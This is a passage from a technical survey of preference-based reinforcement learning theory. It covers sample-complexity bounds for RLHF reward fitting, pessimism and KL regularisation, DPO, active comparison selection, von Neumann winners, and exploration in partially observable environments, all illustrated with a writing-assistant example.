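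The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, split each ranking into pairs and fitted them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error of this method still shrinks as √(d/N) for N rankings. Maximising the likelihood of the complete rankings has the same rate, but their bound for it is worse by a factor of K². They attribute this to a loose analysis, since the full likelihood has the smaller variance when N is large. In their simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood gave smaller errors for K = 4, and its advantage was larger for K = 9. The theory assumes that K stays small because people struggle to rank many things at once, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven.

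### When a good fit gives a bad policy

A small error E guarantees accurate predictions only for pairs like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can be fatal for a policy trained on the fitted reward, using an abstract example with four actions that translates easily into drafts. Each draft is either long or short, and either has a summary or doesn't. The person gives length a weight of −1 and a summary a weight of 0.1, so the rewards are:

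| Draft | Reward |
|---|---|
| Long, with summary | −0.9 |
| Long, no summary | −1 |
| Short, no summary | 0 |
| Short, with summary | 0.1 |

In N − 1 of the comparisons, the person chooses between the two long drafts. In the remaining one, they choose between a long and a short draft, both without a summary. They prefer the short one, but under the Bradley–Terry model they have a 27% chance of picking the long one. If they do, maximum likelihood gives length a positive weight, and the assistant writes long drafts from then on. Each of these drafts is worth at least 1 less than the best choice. The expected loss is at least 0.1 for any N, and it approaches 0.27 as N grows, because all the additional comparisons are about summaries.

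A *pessimistic* learner avoids this mistake by considering every weight vector within the error bound of θ̂. It judges each policy by its value under the least favourable of these vectors, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Write φ̄(π) for the average features of the drafts that policy π produces, and f for the bound on E. With a plain short draft as the zero point, the pessimistic value is

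θ̂ · φ̄(π) − f · √(φ̄(π)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄(π)).

The first term is the estimated reward and the second is a penalty for features that the data barely cover. For a short draft with a summary, the penalty is about f, which shrinks as 1/√N. For a long draft, it is about f√N, which doesn't shrink. With enough data, the assistant writes short drafts with summaries, even though none of the comparisons included one. It can do so because the reward is assumed to be additive, so the value of a summary learned from comparing long drafts also applies to short ones.

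The general guarantee has the same form. A pessimistic learner's loss is at most of order

Λ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N)), with Λ = √(φ̄(π\*)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄(π\*)).

Λ measures *coverage*, meaning how well the compared pairs span the features of the best policy π\*, and smaller values are better. In the example it is close to 1. The data don't have to cover any other policy, since a pessimistic learner avoids options it can't evaluate. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method must lose at least a constant times Λ√(d/N) on some problem, so the dependence on d, N and coverage is unavoidable. This lower bound uses weights of bounded size, however, so it doesn't establish that the exponential factor is necessary.

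Simulations of the four-action example with N from 10 to 500 matched the theory. As N grew, the error E shrank and the pessimistic policy's loss approached zero, but the policy trained on the plain estimate still performed poorly. The assistant could also have avoided the problem with better data. About 10 comparisons between long and short drafts would have reduced its chance of misjudging length to 5%, whereas thousands more comparisons between long drafts would not have reduced it.

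When people compare whole trajectories, the guarantee for the pessimistic policy also requires the learner to know the transition probabilities. When people compare single actions, judging each by the total reward it leads to if all later actions are optimal, the learner can bound its error for optimal behaviour. But pessimism requires such a bound for every policy under consideration, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to get one.

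The analysis also assumes that the features are correct and stay fixed while the learner fits the weights. In a neural network, the features change during training, and the bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that doesn't vanish as N grows. The bound therefore gives no reliable count of the comparisons needed to train a large reward model end to end.

### Staying close to a reference policy

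In practice, developers rarely calculate the pessimistic penalty. Instead, they usually penalise the new policy for departing from a *reference policy* π_ref, which is typically the language model before RLHF. The learner then maximises

average reward − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two policies' choice probabilities differ, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. The best policy for this objective is

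π\*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(η r(s, a)).

If the reference policy writes short and long drafts equally often and short ones are worth 1 more, the best regularised policy writes short drafts 73% of the time at η = 1 and 99% of the time at η = 5.

The penalty makes learning faster because small errors only shift the probabilities of the drafts, instead of switching the learner's choice from one draft to another. Near the optimum, a small shift causes very little loss. In the example with η = 1, overestimating the difference in reward by 0.2 causes a loss of about 0.004, and overestimating it by 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.001. The loss is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks as 1/N. A learner therefore needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best regularised policy, compared with 1/ε² for the unregularised goal.

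The first proofs of this faster rate required data that covered every policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, achieve it with data that cover only the best regularised policy, by adding pessimism. They prove this for noisy ratings and extend it to Bradley–Terry comparisons. They also prove that the sample size must grow in proportion to the largest ratio π\*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s), where π_ref is also the policy that produced the data. But for penalties that grow at least quadratically in the ratio π/π_ref, they get the faster rate without pessimism or any condition on coverage.

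Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that pessimism isn't needed with the KL penalty either. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for π\* keeps the ratio between e^(−η) and e^η, so a policy trained on the plain estimate can't bet everything on a draft that the reference policy almost never writes. For Bradley–Terry data, it is enough to have

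N ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(M/δ) / ε,

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the data cover pairs of drafts from the reference policy. Dropping pessimism makes the calculation simpler, but the guarantee becomes expensive when the penalty is weak. The factor 6η · exp(2η + 1) is about 120 at η = 1 and about 1.8 million at η = 5.

This result is consistent with the failure in the four-draft example. No comparison there included a short draft with a summary, so C is infinite for any reference policy that writes such drafts. Choosing a reference policy that matches the data would make C small but also change the goal. Suppose the reference policy writes short drafts 1% of the time, and short drafts are worth 1 more than long ones. The best regularised policy writes short drafts 2.7% of the time at η = 1 and 60% at η = 5. At η = 1, a learner can quickly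 find the best regularised policy and still give the person the wrong length in 97% of cases.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out how the rate changes as the penalty weakens. They consider S kinds of request and A possible drafts for each, with C now standing for the largest ratio π\*/π_ref. After N noisy ratings, the worst-case loss of the best method is, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of

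ηSAC/N and √(SAC/N).

With SAC = 400 and N = 40,000, this is 0.01 at η = 1 but 0.1 at η = 10 or above. The faster rate therefore gives no advantage once the penalty is weak enough for the policy to follow the reward closely. These figures are for direct ratings, so they don't include the added difficulty of inferring rewards from choices.

Two other recent papers extend the fast rate to related problems. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate when the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from π_ref to π. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) treats decisions with several steps. Both still need data that cover one good policy, and in the second paper this is the best regularised policy.

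### Fitting a reward or fitting a policy

So far the learner has fitted a reward first and then looked for a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the first stage. It rearranges the formula for the best regularised policy to express differences in reward through the policy itself:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/η) · [log(π\*(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π\*(B)/π_ref(B))].

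DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The two approaches give the same result if the data is unlimited and the models can represent both the true reward and the best policy. They differ when either the data or the models are limited.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, first examine models that have unlimited data but are limited in what they can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy, fitting the reward first never does worse than DPO and sometimes does better. If the reverse is true, DPO never does worse. If neither model can represent its target, neither method is better in every case.

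With limited data, the number of parameters also matters. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* derives error bounds that grow with the number of reward parameters for the two-stage method and with the number of policy parameters for DPO. This favours fitting the reward first when a person's preferences are simpler than the behaviour that satisfies them. But if the true reward lies outside the model, the two-stage bound includes a constant error that more data can't remove. With DPO, the learner can control this error by adjusting the KL penalty.

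Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need far more comparisons than fitting a reward model first, even when both models are adequate. In a task they constructed, the reward depends on only k of d features. With N comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/N, because writing the reward in terms of the policy obscures that most features don't matter. A reward model restricted to k features has an error of order k log(d)/N. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these error terms are 1,000/N and about 69/N, so fitting the reward first needs roughly one-fourteenth as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

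Searching over all sets of k features is usually impractical. A more practical method penalises large weights instead, but its error is only guaranteed to be at most of order √(k log(d)/N). In this example, that bound is smaller than DPO's minimum error only up to about 14,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, so the method has a proven advantage only on small datasets.

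## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Suppose the writing assistant can choose which drafts to show the person. Pairing drafts at random wastes the person's time if a feature they care about is rare. Say 1% of drafts contain a table, and the person prefers a draft with a table to the same draft without one 60% of the time. An assistant that shows only such pairs needs about 65 comparisons to learn that the person likes tables. In only about 2% of random pairs does exactly one draft have a table, so random pairing needs about 3,300 comparisons, and more if the drafts' other differences often decide the choice.

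The standard statistical remedy is D-optimal design, in which the learner picks the pairs that maximize the determinant of the data covariance Σ_D. If each comparison tests either length or tables, and a share p of them test length, the determinant is proportional to p(1 − p), so the best design splits the comparisons evenly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) mentions several recent adaptations of this idea and lists ten papers on choosing comparisons, a line of work that includes *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024).

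Choosing comparisons is harder when behaviour unfolds over many steps. Wang and colleagues restrict comparisons to trajectories the learner has produced, because people may struggle to judge artificial ones. The learner therefore has to explore its environment to find trajectories worth comparing.

### Counting surprises

A trajectory is worth asking about if the earlier answers leave its reward open. The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how often this can happen. Take a class of reward functions and a sequence of trajectories x₁, x₂, and so on. Trajectory xᵢ is a surprise at level ε′ if the class contains two functions f and g such that

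√(Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))²) ≤ ε′ but |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ ε′.

In other words, f and g nearly agree on all the earlier trajectories but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is a surprise at the same level ε′, for some ε′ ≥ ε.

If drafts have 20 yes-or-no features and every combination can have its own unrelated reward, each of the million or so combinations can surprise the learner. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, far fewer can. Suppose it is θ · x, where θ and x are vectors of d numbers with length at most 1. Two such functions differ by w · x, where w has length at most 2. Let

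V = (ε′²/4) I + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ xⱼxⱼᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. If the two functions agree on the earlier trajectories to within ε′, then wᵀVw is at most 2ε′². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they can differ by ε′ on xᵢ only if xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ is at least 1/2. Adding xᵢxᵢᵀ to V multiplies its determinant by 1 + xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ, so every surprise multiplies the determinant by at least 1.5. But n vectors of length at most 1 can multiply it by at most (1 + 4n/(dε′²))ᵈ. A sequence of n surprises therefore requires

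1.5ⁿ ≤ (1 + 4n/(dε²))ᵈ.

The left side grows exponentially with n and the right side only polynomially, so n is at most of order d log(1/ε). With d = 10, there can be at most 224 surprises at ε = 0.1 and 348 at ε = 0.01.

### The preference-to-reward interface

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward for every trajectory, but a person making comparisons doesn't supply one. Wang and colleagues connect the two with a *preference-to-reward interface*. It first runs a random policy to obtain a fixed trajectory τ₀, which serves as the zero point. It also keeps a set of candidate reward functions, which at first is the whole class. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory τ, the interface goes through these steps:

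1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the old label.
2. Otherwise, it checks how much the remaining candidates disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they all agree to within 2ε₀, it returns the value given by any one of them, without asking the person.
3. If they disagree by more, it asks the person to compare τ with τ₀ m times and converts the share of wins into a reward difference. A share of 73%, for example, becomes a reward of 1. It then discards every candidate whose squared errors on the differences measured so far add up to more than ε₀²/4.

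If the reward is additive and the interface has already measured the value of brevity and of a summary, it can label a short draft that includes a summary without asking the user.

The eluder dimension limits how often the third step occurs. Whenever the interface asks the person a question, two remaining candidates disagree by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them is wrong by ε₀ or more, even though it fits all the earlier measurements. This can happen at most d_R times, where d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward class after adding a constant to the class to allow for the zero point. The person therefore has to judge at most d_R trajectories, however many episodes the algorithm runs.

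Each of these trajectories requires m comparisons, where m is of order d_R log(d_R/δ)/(γ²ε₀²) and γ is the curvature constant, the smallest slope of the response curve over the possible reward differences. If the algorithm can tolerate reward errors of size g, the total number of comparisons is of order

d_R² / (γ²g²),

up to logarithms. The number of episodes is the same as the algorithm would need if it could see the rewards.

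If the learner asked the person to judge every trajectory, training would stop each time to wait for an answer. Fitting a complete reward function before training avoids the waiting, but without good existing data, the learner must first explore the environment thoroughly enough to find the trajectories that matter. Wang and colleagues point out that this can be at least as hard as the original learning problem. With their interface, the algorithm explores only once.

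Counting episodes and comparisons separately doesn't guarantee that the person will need to make few comparisons. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, where the person compares single steps, the bounds are of order H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(γ²ε²) comparisons. With 50 state–action pairs and 10 steps, the bound on comparisons is at least 80 times the bound on episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants. The interface helps most when the reward is much simpler than the environment.

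*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) studies why so little human feedback is often enough in practice. It cites experiments from 2017 in which people gave feedback on less than 1% of a system's interactions with its environment. In the paper's algorithm, the learner collects a batch of comparisons, fits a reward to them, and keeps that reward fixed while improving the policy over many rounds of simulation. The simulations use more episodes but need no new judgements. The learner asks for more comparisons only after its new policies have reached other parts of the environment.

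The interface also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent. Someone who has just chosen between two drafts is likely to give the same answer if asked again, so the theory fits a group of people with the same reward better than it fits one person. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings, which treats comparisons between several copies of the same two trajectories as independent.

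### Asking while exploring

A learning algorithm that chooses its own comparisons can need fewer of them. Wang and colleagues' P-OMLE (preference-based optimistic maximum likelihood estimation) works this way. It keeps every pair of a reward function and a transition rule that explains the data almost as well as the best pair. From these, it picks the pair and the policy that predict the largest improvement over a fixed trajectory τ₀. It runs that policy, asks for one comparison between the result and τ₀, gathers data about the transitions, and updates the set. If the predicted improvement was accurate, the policy is nearly optimal. The eluder dimension limits how often the prediction can be inaccurate.

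The number of episodes and the number of comparisons are both at most of order

H² d_P E² ln M_P / ε² + H² d_R ln M_R / (γ²ε²),

again up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning how the environment works. In it, M_P is the number of candidate transition rules, d_P measures how often they can surprise the learner, and E is the number of policies it runs in each round to gather data, which is often 1. The second term is the cost of learning the reward, with M_R candidate reward functions of eluder dimension d_R. H is the number of steps per episode, and ε is the acceptable loss.

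The same base algorithm combined with the interface needs a number of comparisons proportional to d_R³, whereas P-OMLE's bound is linear in d_R. But P-OMLE's bound also depends on the complexity of the environment, because the learner asks for a comparison in every round. Both bounds contain 1/γ², which can grow exponentially with H. Wang and colleagues conjecture that replacing the worst-case slope with a local measure could reduce this factor.

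### Randomising instead of searching

P-OMLE's search over all plausible rewards, transition rules and policies is rarely practical. Even with 10 states and 5 actions, there are about 10 million ways to assign an action to each state. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun replace the search with random noise. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

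Their learner fits the reward weights to the answers so far, then adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that the questions have covered less. It adds noise to its estimates of future reward in a similar way. Sometimes the noise raises the estimated value of an unfamiliar action, so the learner tries it. Because the noisy reward gives every step a score, the learner can find the best policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the episode. An uncertainty bonus for a whole trajectory doesn't generally split into per-step scores. For the Bradley–Terry model, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, steps and actions.

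In each round, the learner runs its newest policy and the previous one. It then draws pairs of reward functions from its noisy estimate and measures their average disagreement about how much better one trajectory is than the other. It asks the person only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold ε. A lower threshold means more questions but less regret. If ε = T^(−c) for some c between 0 and 1/2, then over T rounds regret grows as T^(1−c) and the number of questions as T^(2c), ignoring other factors. For T = 10,000, setting c = 1/4 gives 1,000 for regret and 100 for questions, while c = 1/2 gives 100 for regret and 10,000 for questions, or one per round. An earlier lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues implies that no method can achieve a better tradeoff in terms of T.

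The ignored factors are large, however. The bound on questions also grows as d⁴, which is 10,000 for 10 features, and as 1/γ² when γ is small. Randomisation makes the computation feasible, but the bound still grows exponentially with the size of reward differences. For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a reward function and a transition rule from its posterior distribution and acts as if they were correct. The tradeoff between regret and questions depends on T in the same way, but the guarantee holds only on average over the learner's prior.

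### When optimism asks the wrong questions

An optimistic learner can pick comparisons that don't resolve its uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025) show this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* with an example of three actions, which could be three formats for a draft. Format A has a reward of 1, and B and C have a reward of 0. The reference policy produces all three equally often, and the learner is given only that rewards lie between 0 and r_max.

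Li and Yan first analyse VPO, an optimistic method in which the learner draws both drafts from its current policy. It favours reward functions that fit the answers and predict a large improvement over a fixed *calibration policy*, which in this example writes A more than half the time. With probability 4/9, neither draft in the first comparison is in format A. The learner can then maximise the predicted improvement by assuming that A is worth 0 and that the better of B and C is worth r_max. It almost stops writing A and keeps comparing B with C, which reveals nothing about A. Li and Yan prove that, with KL penalty strength 1/η, the learner has at least a 16% chance of losing 1/2 or more per round until round e^(ηr_max)/2. For η = 1 and r_max = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

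The methods XPO and SELM instead draw the second draft from the reference policy, which leads to comparisons with drafts that nearly always lose. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy writes each of two good formats with probability 1/κ and otherwise writes a bad one. With probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 per round until round κ or e^(r_max)/2, whichever comes first. This proves an exponentially long delay only if the reference policy writes good drafts exponentially rarely.

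Their own method, like Wu and Sun's, compares a draft from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It measures potential improvement relative to the current policy rather than a fixed one. In the first example, a learner that had settled on B and C would then find the largest potential improvement in A and try it.

The regret of this method grows as

T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of actions, r_max and log T. The exponent is 2/3 at η = 1 and 0.55 at η = 5, and it approaches 1/2 as the penalty weakens. The bound also grows as κ^(1/η), where κ now limits how much more often the reference policy may write a clearly worse draft than a clearly better one. Earlier optimistic methods have regret of order √T, but with factors that are exponential in quantities like ηr_max. For a million rounds at η = 1, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the slower rate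 gives the smaller bound once the exponential factor is more than about 10 times the polynomial one. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factor. Their proof covers only a fixed set of actions, without different requests.

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, had already avoided exponential dependence on the reward range, disproving a conjecture that this might be impossible. Li and Yan claim more broadly that theirs is the first online method whose regret is polynomial in every parameter of the model.

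### When exploration is unnecessary

Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can sometimes do without optimism altogether. In each round of their *greedy sampling* method, the learner draws one draft from its current policy and one from the reference policy. It fits a reward to all the answers so far and switches to the best KL-regularised policy for that reward. It adds no bonus for uncertainty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its regret over T rounds is at most of order

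e^η · d_E · log(M_R T/δ),

where d_E is an eluder dimension for reward differences. Regret here means the shortfall from the best regularised policy.

Optimism is unnecessary here for the same reason that pessimism was with recorded data. The KL penalty and the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 keep the ratio of the learner's policy to the reference policy at or above e^(−η). The learner therefore can't abandon format A after one unlucky comparison, so it keeps exploring. The narrow reward range also prevents the problem of hopeless opponents, because no draft can beat another more than 73% of the time.

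If rewards ranged up to r_max, the smallest possible ratio would be e^(−ηr_max), which reintroduces the exponential quantity from Li and Yan's first example. Greedy sampling is therefore safe when η times the reward range is small. Li and Yan report that the best penalty weights for InstructGPT were about 0.01 to 0.02, or η between 50 and 100. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, e^η would then be at least 5 × 10²¹, making the guarantee useless.

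In simulations with six actions and η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that regret grew at about the same rate for greedy and optimistic learners. Total regret was slightly higher for greedy learners, as their larger constant would suggest. Wu and colleagues didn't simulate penalties weak enough for the theory to predict trouble.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose a person prefers draft A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No reward function can produce this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. Wang and colleagues handle such cases by using M(τ, τ′), the probability that the person prefers τ to τ′, directly. The learner looks for a *von Neumann winner* instead of an optimal policy. This is a policy, possibly random, that wins at least half the time on average against any other. In this example, the von Neumann winner writes each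 draft a third of the time. Against a policy that always writes A, for example, it wins with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2.

To find a von Neumann winner, the learner plays a game against a copy of itself in which the person judges each round. If the person's preference depends only on the final state, both players can run a standard algorithm for changing rewards, with one receiving 1 and the other 0 after each comparison. For S states and A actions, this takes about S²AH³/ε² rounds, up to logarithms. For preferences over whole trajectories, an adapted version of optimistic maximum likelihood needs about

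d_P E ln M_P / ε² + d_M ln M_M / ε²

rounds, where M_M is the number of candidate preference functions and d_M their eluder dimension. Neither bound contains γ. The learner is judged on choice probabilities rather than rewards, so it never has to infer how large a gap lies behind a 99.99% preference.

Later work adds a KL penalty for both players. Ye and colleagues (2024) used optimism, and their results imply regret of order √T. Wu and colleagues reduced this to log T with greedy sampling, but their bounds are much looser without a reward function. With data collected in advance and η = 1, the factor that depends on η increases from about 120 under the Bradley–Terry model to about 95,000 for general preferences.

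A von Neumann winner can also be a bad choice when outcomes depend on chance, even if the person does have a reward function. Suppose the assistant can deliver a draft with reward 0 or use a tool that produces a draft with reward 3 with probability 0.6 and reward −10 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers the tool's draft 57% of the time, so the von Neumann winner always uses the tool, although the tool's average reward is −2.2. Wang and colleagues state that the von Neumann winner matches the optimal policy if a reward function exists and transitions are deterministic. When either condition fails, a learner can find the von Neumann winner and still leave the person worse off.

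## Why hidden states can make learning exponentially hard, and when they do not

In most POMDP theory, the learner sees its rewards but not the state. Suppose the writing assistant is helping someone with a report over 11 rounds. In each of the first 10, it picks one of four ways to continue. Only one keeps the person interested, and the assistant doesn't know which. The other three lose the person's interest for good. During these rounds, the person politely reacts the same way whether or not they are interested. In the last round, they accept the report if they are still interested, which earns the assistant a reward of 1, and otherwise reject it.

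Theorists call this a *combination lock*. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of choices, and only one leads to acceptance. A rejection looks the same whether the assistant made its first wrong choice in the first round or the tenth, so it rules out only one sequence. The assistant has to write about 520,000 reports to have an even chance of finding the right sequence.

If the assistant could see whether the person was interested, it would fail at most 30 times. It could try different openings until one kept the person's interest, then reuse that opening while trying different second steps, and so on. With four options, it would make at most three mistakes per round. The lock has only two hidden states, and the right sequence is trivial to use once the assistant knows it, so all the difficulty is in learning the sequence.

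With A actions and H steps, there are A^(H−1) action sequences, so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016). In their version, the learner takes H actions and the final reward is noisy, which makes the problem equivalent to finding the best of A^H slot machines. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of A^H/ε² episodes.

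### How a weak signal breaks the lock

Now suppose the person clicks "like" after each continuation with probability 0.6 if they are interested and 0.4 if they aren't. The assistant can test the four openings separately by counting the likes that immediately follow each one. It then fixes the best opening, tests the second steps, and so on. With 220 reports for each of the 40 options, or 8,800 in total, the assistant has about a 95% chance of choosing correctly at every step. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the same method takes about 910,000 reports, which is hardly better than trying every sequence.

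The *weakly revealing condition* of Liu and colleagues measures the strength of such a signal. It uses the observation matrix 𝕆, which has a column for each hidden state and a row for each possible observation:

| | Interested | Not interested |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No like | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. This matrix leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, which gives a singular value of 1. It turns (1, −1) into (0.2, −0.2), which gives a singular value of 0.2. Only the second direction matters here, because moving probability from "not interested" to "interested" changes the belief along (1, −1). So if the probability that the person is interested rises by 10 percentage points, the probability of a like rises by only 2 points.

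With S hidden states, the condition requires that at every step h

σ_S(𝕆ₕ) ≥ α > 0,

where σ_S is the smallest of the S singular values, and α is the *revealing constant*. For clicks at 0.6 and 0.4, α = 0.2. At 0.51 and 0.49 it is 0.02. At 0.5 and 0.5 the singular values are 1 and 0, so α = 0 and the condition fails, as it does in the original lock.

The condition applies to mixtures of states as well as to single states. Suppose a person may love, not care about, or hate the current draft, and clicks "like" with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 respectively. Each attitude produces a different click rate, but someone who certainly doesn't care clicks half the time, and so does someone equally likely to love or hate the draft. The assistant can't distinguish these two situations from one click per episode, however often it repeats the episode. Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest singular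 value is above zero exactly when any two mixtures with no state in common give different distributions of observations. This requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood

The learner in the lock example knew what a like meant and that lost interest never returned. Usually the learner has to estimate both the observation matrix and the transition rule. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin and colleagues, 2020) gave the first provably efficient way to explore under the weakly revealing condition. "Undercomplete" means that there are no more states than observations. Liu and colleagues replaced the paper's algorithm with a simpler one, *optimistic maximum likelihood estimation* (OMLE). It works like the P-OMLE method for comparisons, except that the learner sees its rewards and each candidate is a complete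 model of the POMDP, including the observation matrix. The learner keeps every model that satisfies the weakly revealing condition with constant α and has a log-likelihood within β of the best. In each episode, it runs the policy with the highest reward predicted by any of these models.

The margin β is chosen so that the true model very probably stays in the set. It grows roughly with H(S²A + SO), the number of probabilities the learner must estimate, where O is the number of possible observations. As with P-OMLE, either the policy gets about as much reward as its model predicted and is nearly optimal, or the new data are evidence against that model.

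The revealing constant determines how much the learner can infer from those data about other policies. In the example, if a share q of people click "like" at some step, the probability that a person is interested there is (q − 0.4)/0.2. A click rate of 52% means 60% are interested, and 53% means 65% are, so an error of one percentage point in the click rate becomes an error of five points in the estimated share who are interested. In general, the conversion can magnify errors by a factor of order 1/α. If α is zero, the learner can't make the conversion, and what it learns from one sequence of actions may not help it predict the result of another.

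Liu and colleagues prove that over T episodes the learning regret of OMLE is at most

poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α, log(T/δ)) · √T

with probability 1 − δ, where "poly" stands for some polynomial. The number of episodes needed to find an ε-optimal policy is therefore polynomial in the same quantities and grows as 1/ε². Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, give the best known version of this bound, which is of order

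S²OA(1 + SA/O)H³ / (α²ε²)

up to logarithms. Their α uses a different norm, but it has the same value of 0.2 in the example. For ε = 0.5, the bound is then 16,000H³, ignoring constants. With 11 rounds that is 21 million episodes, more than the number of sequences in the lock. The bound falls below the number of sequences at 14 rounds. At 21 rounds it is about 150 million, compared with a trillion sequences. The guarantee rules out exponential growth, but it doesn't show that a short task needs few interactions.

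### When the state takes several steps to show

A second click can separate the mixtures that one click can't. If the person's attitude stays the same, someone who doesn't care will like two drafts in a row 25% of the time, while someone who is equally likely to love or hate them will do so 41% of the time. The multi-step version of the condition uses a larger matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of each sequence of m observations, given the hidden state and the m − 1 actions between them, and requires its smallest singular value to be at least α. With two possible observations, m clicks give 2^m sequences, so a modest m can provide enough sequences to distinguish many hidden states.

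At each step, only one sequence of actions needs to reveal the state. But the learner has to find that sequence, so the multi-step version of OMLE follows its optimistic policy for only the first h steps of an episode and then acts randomly. It repeats this for every h from 0 to H − m. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in S, O, H, 1/α and A^m.

The exponential growth in m is unavoidable. If the person's reactions are informative only after the right m − 1 actions, those actions form a smaller combination lock. Liu and colleagues prove that some such problems require on the order of A^(m−1) episodes even though α is at least 1. With four actions, a state that takes six steps to detect can require 256 times as many episodes as one that takes two.

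### Lower bounds for faint and rare signals

Liu and colleagues also proved that the number of episodes must sometimes grow as 1/α, which left a gap below the 1/α² in the upper bound. Chen and colleagues closed it. When one observation is enough to reveal something about the state, they show that the hardest problems require on the order of

S√O · AH / (α²ε²)

episodes, unless guessing the sequence is cheaper. When m steps are necessary, with m at least 2, the bound is of order

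max(S^1.5, SA) · √O · A^(m−1)H / (α²ε²),

ignoring a factor of 1/m.

The proof uses a more elaborate lock. The learner starts in a part of the environment that it can see, where it picks an entrance to the lock. One entrance leads to the good hidden state with probability ε, and all the others lead to the bad one. Inside, the learner can either guess the combination or take an action that ends the episode without reward but produces one informative observation. This observation is drawn uniformly from O possibilities if the state was bad, and from a distribution that differs from uniform by about σ if the state was good.

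To check an entrance, the learner has to detect a difference of size σ that occurs only a fraction ε of the time, so the overall difference is σε. Detecting a departure from uniformity of that size takes on the order of √O/(σε)² observations, and the learner has to repeat the check for about SAH entrances. If σ = 0.2, then 1/(σε)² is 25 when the good state always follows from the right entrance, and 2,500 when it follows 10% of the time. The bound multiplies 1/α² by 1/ε² because the difference to be detected is the product σε, and the factor √O is why a large number of possible reactions can slow learning.

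The same lock shows that a learner may have to give up reward to get information. When one observation reveals the state, the learner can earn reward and collect evidence at the same time, and its regret can grow as √T. In the lock, the informative action never earns reward. Suppose the learner spends n episodes on informative actions and then exploits what it has learned. The first part adds about n to the regret, and the remaining errors add about 1/√n in each later episode, or T/√n in total. The total regret is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and it is then of order T^(2/3) too. Chen and colleagues prove that for m ≥ 2 no algorithm can improve on this growth in T while keeping its regret polynomial in the other quantities. They suggest that √T might be possible if every sequence of actions revealed something about the state.

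### Few episodes can still mean too much computing

OMLE needs fewer episodes because it does a huge amount of computing. Liu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward search over models and policies takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO. For the 11-round report with clicks, HS²A + HSO is 220, and e²²⁰ is more than 10⁹⁵.

Part of the difficulty remains even if the learner knows the model. Finding the best policy for a known model is called *planning*, and the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The best action may depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with H.

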